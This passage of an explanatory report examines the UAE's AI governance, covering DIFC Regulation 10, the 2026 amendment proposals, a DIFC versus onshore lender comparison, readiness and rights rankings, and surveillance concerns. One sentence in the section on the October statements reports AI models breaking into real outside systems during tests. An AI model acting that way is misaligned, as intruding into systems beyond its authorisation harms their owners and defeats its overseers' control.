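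The idea goes back to the consultation on the original rule. DIFC Authority's *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023) called generative and machine-learning systems "still a vastly unknown quantity" and noted that some governments were trying to regulate the algorithms themselves. The DIFC preferred a "small but important first step" that would apply familiar data protection duties to AI and encourage firms to use existing codes. The paper also asked whether governments should agree on common principles, and which international body should lead the work. Because those questions were still open, the DIFC had good reason not to impose one standard.

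The approach suits a zone full of international firms. A bank that already uses NIST's framework in New York can cite it in the DIFC instead of adopting a local equivalent. Customers benefit less, because two companies' notices may describe different codes without indicating which is stricter. The approach also relies on customers, journalists or the Commissioner to notice when a firm has chosen a weak code.

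An advisory committee recommends improvements to Regulation 10 and its guidance. According to the DIFC, its members include other privacy regulators as well as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Future of Privacy Forum and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The committee also works on certification and the ASO's role, and is supposed to hold the Commissioner to a high standard of accountability. But its recommendations go to the Commissioner, and the DIFC describes no power to enforce them.

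The DIFC also planned an "accelerator" that would review the privacy safeguards in a System's design and be compatible with any regulatory sandbox (a scheme for testing products under supervision). Waystone reports that a Regulation 10 accelerator has since had a soft launch.

### The 2026 proposals

On 18 June 2026 the DIFC published Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, with comments due by 18 July. Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026) reports that the proposed changes are meant to make the framework clearer and more practical as AI spreads through financial services. The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) concludes that the amendments would refine Regulation 10 without changing how it divides responsibility between Deployers and Operators.

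Several changes concern the user notice. One would replace "principles" with "policy frameworks" in the clause on codes, so that firms could cite a wider range of documents. The AI Charter, a self-described framework, would fit the new wording well, although a firm could arguably already cite it as a set of principles.

The present text does not specify what the notice should say when no suitable code exists. A new sub-clause would require the notice to describe the privacy measures in the System's design in that case. The Commissioner "and any relevant advisory body" could also request an impact assessment, or convene a review and audit body to make recommendations. If "any relevant advisory body" includes the present committee, the committee would gain a formal role in examining individual Systems.

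Safety would be added to the existing design concepts. Firms would need safeguards that identify how a System uses data, assess the risk of harm, including physical harm, and reduce discriminatory results. The security concept, which now lists reputational, psychological, financial and professional harm, would also cover physical harm. New guidance would require devices to deliver the notice through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant. For example, a delivery robot that films passers-by might have to give the notice aloud because it has no web page to display.

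The ASO would need a data protection officer's competencies, as well as regulatory, technical and organisational knowledge of AI governance and certification. Hadef & Partners warn firms not to assume that their existing data protection officer would qualify. A firm that does not need an ASO would still have to make someone responsible for compliance.

The largest addition is Regulation 11, which would let the Commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks. A company with a recognised certificate might then avoid a full DIFC assessment, depending largely on what the certificate covers. In November 2026 the DIFC itself obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as TradeArabia's *DIFC first to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026) reports. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, while Regulation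 10 requires particular Systems to meet the certification requirements. The Commissioner would have to decide whether ISO certification can substitute for certification under Regulation 10.

Hadef & Partners' clause-by-clause summary mentions neither the AI Charter nor any federal body. The amendments therefore seem more closely tied to international certification than to federal AI policy.

The DIFC does not appear to have enacted the amendments by early December 2026. In August, Noqta described them as still moving through the legislative process. In October, Amiri mentioned the 2023 rule but no revised version. The process has taken longer than last time, when the regulations came into force three and a half months after comments closed. Until the DIFC enacts the amendments, firms must follow the 2023 text. The DIFC Authority told readers of the earlier paper not to act on draft regulations,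 and promised a notice on its website when the regulations became law.

### One lender in two places

The table compares two lenders that use AI to score individuals' loan applications, one that the DFSA supervises in the DIFC and one that the Central Bank licenses in onshore Dubai. Each lender buys its scoring system from a vendor, which runs it on the lender's behalf, and applicants use the lender's website.

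| Document | Lender in the DIFC | Lender in onshore Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| DIFC Data Protection Law and Regulation 10 | Binding | Not applicable, unless it processes data in the DIFC |
| DFSA rules | Binding | Not applicable |
| Federal Central Bank law of 2025 and the Central Bank's regulations | Not applicable | Binding |
| Federal data protection law | Not applicable | Binding, but not for banking and credit data |
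| Central Bank's 2026 AI guidance | Not applicable | Guidance |
| UAE regulators' joint guidelines on enabling technologies | Guidance | Guidance |
| Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit and the OECD, UNESCO and NIST documents | Guidance, but any claim to follow them must be true | Guidance |
| AI Charter and federal AI ethics guidelines | Guidance | Guidance |
| 2026 proposals for Regulations 10 and 11 | Draft, not yet binding | Not applicable |
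| National AI Strategy 2031, Dubai's Blueprint and the AI-native plan | No duties | No duties |
| Dubai's AI policies for government bodies | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In the DIFC, the lender is the Deployer and the vendor is the Operator. The lender must tell applicants how the System works and which codes its developers followed. It needs an ASO and certification only if its scoring method is new or different and raises the risk. It must carry out a data protection impact assessment in either case, because automated scoring is high-risk processing. Bird & Bird report that failing to carry out a mandatory assessment can now bring a fine of $25,000 to $50,000.

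Onshore, the lender's main obligations come from banking law. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) identifies Federal Decree-Law No. 6 of 2025, which governs the Central Bank and financial institutions, as the law that protects bank customers' data. The general data protection law has a smaller role because it excludes banking and credit data, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025). In its AI guidance, the Central Bank nevertheless expects firms to comply with the general law. The exclusion and the guidance could be consistent if the exclusion does not cover other data a scoring model may use, such as an applicant's location or browsing history.

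An onshore lender has plenty of guidance to consult, including the Central Bank's note and the UAE AI Office's *AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, which is part of a toolkit "of self-governing nature". None of these documents by itself gives a rejected applicant a legal claim. Onshore guidance and DIFC law differ most clearly on human review. The Central Bank's guidance says that customers should be able to ask for a human review, while Article 38 of the DIFC's Data Protection Law gives people the right to require a manual review of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them.

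DIFC law applies to the zone's companies even when they serve mainland customers, as the new federal decree-law that Jain describes allows. A resident of onshore Dubai who applied to both lenders could therefore complain to the Commissioner about only one of the two scores.

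## How has the UAE's approach to AI governance been described internationally?

International descriptions of the UAE's AI governance depend heavily on what the observer measures. Rankings of government readiness place the country well above the regional average. Human rights groups say the state uses AI to watch its residents and faces few independent checks. Regulation 10 appears mainly in legal databases, one of which attributes it to the wrong government.

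### How the UAE presents itself

The International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the Cabinet approved in 2024, is the UAE's formal statement to other governments. According to the government's summary, it aims to strengthen the country's position as a global leader and sets out six principles for AI in the UAE: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety.

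The Stance expands on the AI Charter and, like the Charter, relies largely on voluntary commitments. As evidence of its ethics, the summary cites a framework of AI principles that the UAE has adopted. As evidence of safety, it cites the national Cybersecurity Council and the UAE's membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the G7's voluntary guidelines for AI developers. It does not mention Regulation 10, although a rule backed by fines would be stronger evidence than either framework. This is probably because the Stance presents federal policy, and the DIFC makes its own rules.

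In July 2026 Al Olama represented the UAE's president in Geneva at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Al Bayan reports that he urged governments to stop regulating the technology and start governing its impact and results. He also said that success would depend on public trust as well as having the most advanced models. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) adds that he wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure.

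Regulation 10 only partly follows that advice. It lets people challenge the outcome of a System's processing, whichever model produced it, but it also regulates the technology by requiring algorithms that seek human intervention.

### The October statements and the calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

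Al Olama took a different line in an interview with CNBC, which Al Bayan reported on 8 October. He said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, and described its attitude as "cautious optimism". He thought the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI labs, he acknowledged some risks but said that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. That is hard to accept given the record of the previous months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests.

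The two sides are closer than the talk of brakes suggests. Amodei opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published a month after the interview, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

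Al Olama wants companies to answer for their products too. He objected to AI developers calling themselves "labs", because the word suggests non-profit bodies working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. But he did not propose that governments delay a model's release. Regulation 10 could not be used to do so, since it governs the use of personal data and has no test for how dangerous a model's abilities are.

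A week later Al Olama sounded more cautious. *Omar Al Olama* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it received broader decision-making powers. *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) reports that he also said the major powers should agree on rules for AI in weapons.

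Regulation 10 already applies a version of the first idea by making certification a condition of certain high-risk uses. The federal government's two-year target for agentic AI puts more emphasis on speed. Al Olama also told the UN about a new system that uses AI to speed up legislative drafting. These plans could fit his principle if AI agents start with routine tasks, but a deadline gives officials a reason to hand over harder decisions early.

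### Readiness and capacity rankings

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the best-known ranking of how well governments can use AI to benefit the public. In the 2025 edition, the UAE came 23rd of 195 countries with 66.87 points out of 100, according to a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. The average for the Middle East and North Africa was 44.09. Saudi Arabia led the region in 15th place, and the United States came first overall with 87.20.

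The UAE's apparent steep fall may reflect a change in what Oxford Insights measures rather than a decline in the government's capability. A year earlier, the UAE ranked first in the region and 13th in the world, according to the headline of *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA on AI readiness* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025), though the article's text gives the world rank as 12th. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition used 69 indicators in six groups, with separate ones for governance and for resilience to the social, economic and environmental effects of AI.

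The summary does not break down the UAE's score, so it is unclear what lowered it. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* identifies governance capacity, data foundations and skills as the main differences between countries. The unfinished federal data protection law could plausibly have lowered the UAE's score on the first two.

Stanford University's AI Index is an annual collection of AI statistics. Aletihad's *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), a report from the state news agency, puts the UAE among the top countries for institutional support for AI strategy, awareness and governance. It adds that people in the UAE use AI more than the country's income would predict. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* likewise emphasises adoption, talent, skills and private investment.

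Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a policy chapter covering national strategies, legislation, public investment and "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own infrastructure, data and models. None of these measures how well the law protects people, because a country can do well on several of them without giving anyone a right to complain about an AI system.

An earlier Stanford ranking, which combined such statistics into one score, put the UAE fifth in the world. Middle East AI News' *UAE ranks 5th in new HAI global AI Index* lists UAE scores of 5.40 for its AI economy and 4.87 for infrastructure, where only the United States and China did better among the top five. The UAE scored 4.56 on policy and governance, slightly ahead of India and China.

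### Rights-based rankings

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group founded in 2020, assesses whether countries' AI policies fit democratic values. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), CAIDP's founder presents the 2026 edition of this assessment, which sorts 90 countries into five tiers. The top tier includes Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The fourth tier, for "limited alignment", contains Russia, China, India and "many Middle East countries". The UAE is probably in the fourth tier, but the presentation does not name it.

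The criteria help explain why a Gulf state would score poorly. Seven of the 12 metrics assess whether a country has endorsed or implemented international texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Others cover public participation, algorithmic transparency and the independence of the AI agency. The UAE's new federal Authority would probably score poorly on independence, because it reports to the Cabinet and the AI minister chairs it.

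Regulation 10 should count in the UAE's favour on transparency. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) recommends that people be able to contest adverse outcomes, and the regulation allows this. But it covers only people whose data falls under the DIFC's law, so there is good reason to give it limited weight in a ranking of whole countries.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, covers accountability, transparency, the protection of rights, skills and public services in 135 countries and territories. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reports that the Middle East averaged 32.07 out of 100 in the 2026 edition and that Jordan came second in the region with 40.46. The article gives no figure for the UAE, but unless the UAE came first in the region, it scored no higher than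 Jordan.

A country can score well on AI readiness and badly on rights because the same fact can raise one score and lower the other. For example, if a police force connects thousands of cameras to facial recognition software, the network may count on a readiness index as a sign of good infrastructure and a public sector willing to adopt AI. The country's score on a rights index would depend partly on who authorised the network and whether anyone can challenge a false match.

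A government that faces no elections can set a national AI target and move money and staff towards it quickly, which helps with readiness, but it also has one less check on how it uses AI.

A country can have both qualities. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands rank second and fourth for readiness and are in CAIDP's top tier. The United States ranks first for readiness but has fallen to CAIDP's third tier because its government withdrew from international commitments on AI.

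### How policy databases classify the rules

Researchers often start from databases when comparing countries, but some labels on the UAE's entries are misleading. The AGORA database lists Regulation 10 as "enacted by the government of the United Arab Emirates", although the DIFC Authority's board made it under the zone's own law. A researcher counting national AI laws from this entry would wrongly conclude that the UAE has a binding rule for the whole country.

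The entry has other weaknesses. It gives 1 September 2023 as the date of both proposal and enactment, although consultation began that April. Its summary is machine-generated, and an editor has not yet reviewed it. Its copy of the text omits the official guidance in the footnotes.

The AI Charter contains no test and requires nothing of developers, but Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* classifies it as a national "testing requirement" for AI development. A reader who relied on these two databases would think the UAE had binding national rules on personal data and testing, when it has a free-zone regulation and a statement of principles.

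The UAE's own contact point submitted the entry on the National AI Strategy 2031 in the OECD's database of AI policies. The entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), states that nobody has evaluated the strategy. The lack of an evaluation weakens the claim in Middle East AI News that the UAE has made progress on all eight of its objectives, at least if the claim implies a formal review.

The entry also lists an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" as the strategy's mechanism for coordination between governments, but the panel was only an aspiration in the strategy. The entry still names the UAE AI Office as the responsible body, although the new federal Authority has taken over its functions.

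### Think tanks on the UAE's strengths

Most think tanks treat the UAE as an emerging AI power and discuss its regulation as part of that. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) assess the country for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in *The new playbook for AI leadership*. Their five criteria are strategic vision, governance capacity, human capital, innovation and industrial capacity. They credit the UAE's rapid progress to state coordination, long-term planning and money from government-controlled funds. Ray and colleagues disclose that Google paid for the report and that the UAE's embassy supports the centre that produced it, though not this particular work. The Council's policy gives it control over its conclusions.

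"Governance capacity" in studies like this mostly means a government's ability to carry out its plans, which is separate from limits on the government itself. Rice University's Baker Institute (2026) also stresses capacity, arguing that the Gulf states play a major part in AI that is often left out of accounts of a race between the US and China.

A College of Europe brief calls the UAE a pioneer for its national AI strategy and its early appointment of an AI minister. However, the brief finds the closest regulatory match to the EU's AI Act in Saudi Arabia, whose ethics principles also sort AI systems by level of risk.

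The DIFC presents Regulation 10 as the first rule of its kind in the region. The claim is more plausible for binding rules on AI and personal data than for AI policy in general, because the UAE and its neighbours had already published AI strategies and principles.

### Surveillance, oversight and state ownership

The strongest criticism concerns policing. The AI Justice Atlas, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reports that UAE police use AI for surveillance and facial recognition through the Oyoon and Falcon Eye systems, and that the country plans to introduce predictive policing. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* contrasts the national strategy's commitment to responsible AI with a centralised system that uses biometric data to flag "suspicious" behaviour.

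The authorities defend such measures as "proactive safety" that prevents crimes before they happen. Some observers in the region accept that reasoning. *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, from the Bahraini think tank Derasat, counts AI's help in collecting evidence and identifying suspects among the country's achievements. Derasat expects the Charter to support further use of AI by the security services and the armed forces. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, but it leaves open who checks the police when the software is wrong.

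Regulation 10 offers little help here. It does not govern police cameras in Dubai outside the DIFC, and the federal data protection law excludes personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Inside the DIFC, a firm must list in its register the authorities with which it regularly shares data, but only "to the extent permitted by applicable laws". If another law required secrecy, the person concerned might never find out that their data had been shared.

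Critics also point to the lack of independent oversight. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, reports that political parties are banned and that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. It gives the UAE 5 out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* describes severe restrictions on free expression and a 2025 court decision upholding the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents.

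These conditions affect AI governance even where the rules are good. Regulation 10 relies partly on outsiders to notice weak codes and false claims in firms' notices. Journalists and campaigners do much of that work in other countries, but in the UAE they take a greater personal risk in doing it, especially if the state owns the firm.

That is a real possibility because the state owns or directs much of the industry. Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* that a World Bank report praised the UAE's Falcon language models. Their developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, is part of the Abu Dhabi government's research organisation. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company.

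State money can pay for projects that private investors would avoid, which is why Ray and colleagues count it as a strength. It also gives the people who decide how strictly to regulate AI a stake in its developers. Al Olama's argument that AI companies should be held to account as businesses applies to state-owned ones too, but he has not explained who would hold those companies to account.

### "Light-touch", "soft law" and "pro-innovation"

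The UAE's main federal documents on AI are well described as "soft law", meaning guidance that people are expected to follow but that no court will enforce. The Blavatnik School of Government calls the AI Charter, the ethics principles and a guideline on AI in government services "general, non-binding guidelines". "Soft law" does not describe the whole country's approach, however, because Regulation 10 is binding.

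General laws can also make people liable for how they use AI. The Atlas cites *Arabyads Holding Ltd v Gulrez Marghoob Alam*, in which the Abu Dhabi Global Market courts confirmed, without needing an AI statute, that lawyers may have to pay costs personally if they submit unchecked legal authorities that an AI system made up.

The label "light-touch" is accurate for only some companies. A developer training a large model onshore is not subject to any general AI statute, while a DIFC firm may need certification before it can use AI for high-risk processing. The label describes enforcement better than the text of the rules, since there is no public record of a penalty under Regulation 10.

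This description fits the UAE's control of speech least well. Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE's rules keep AI from spreading misinformation, and the restrictions that Human Rights Watch describes would affect a chatbot's operator as well as a newspaper. A company may therefore have few specific duties regarding its model's safety but face strict limits on what the model can tell the public.

The term "pro-innovation" describes a government's aims much more than its rules. Al Olama calls the UAE's regulations proactive but not restrictive, and says no other country has anything like them. The DIFC promotes Regulation 10 in similar terms, although the rule began with a ban on some commercial uses of AI.
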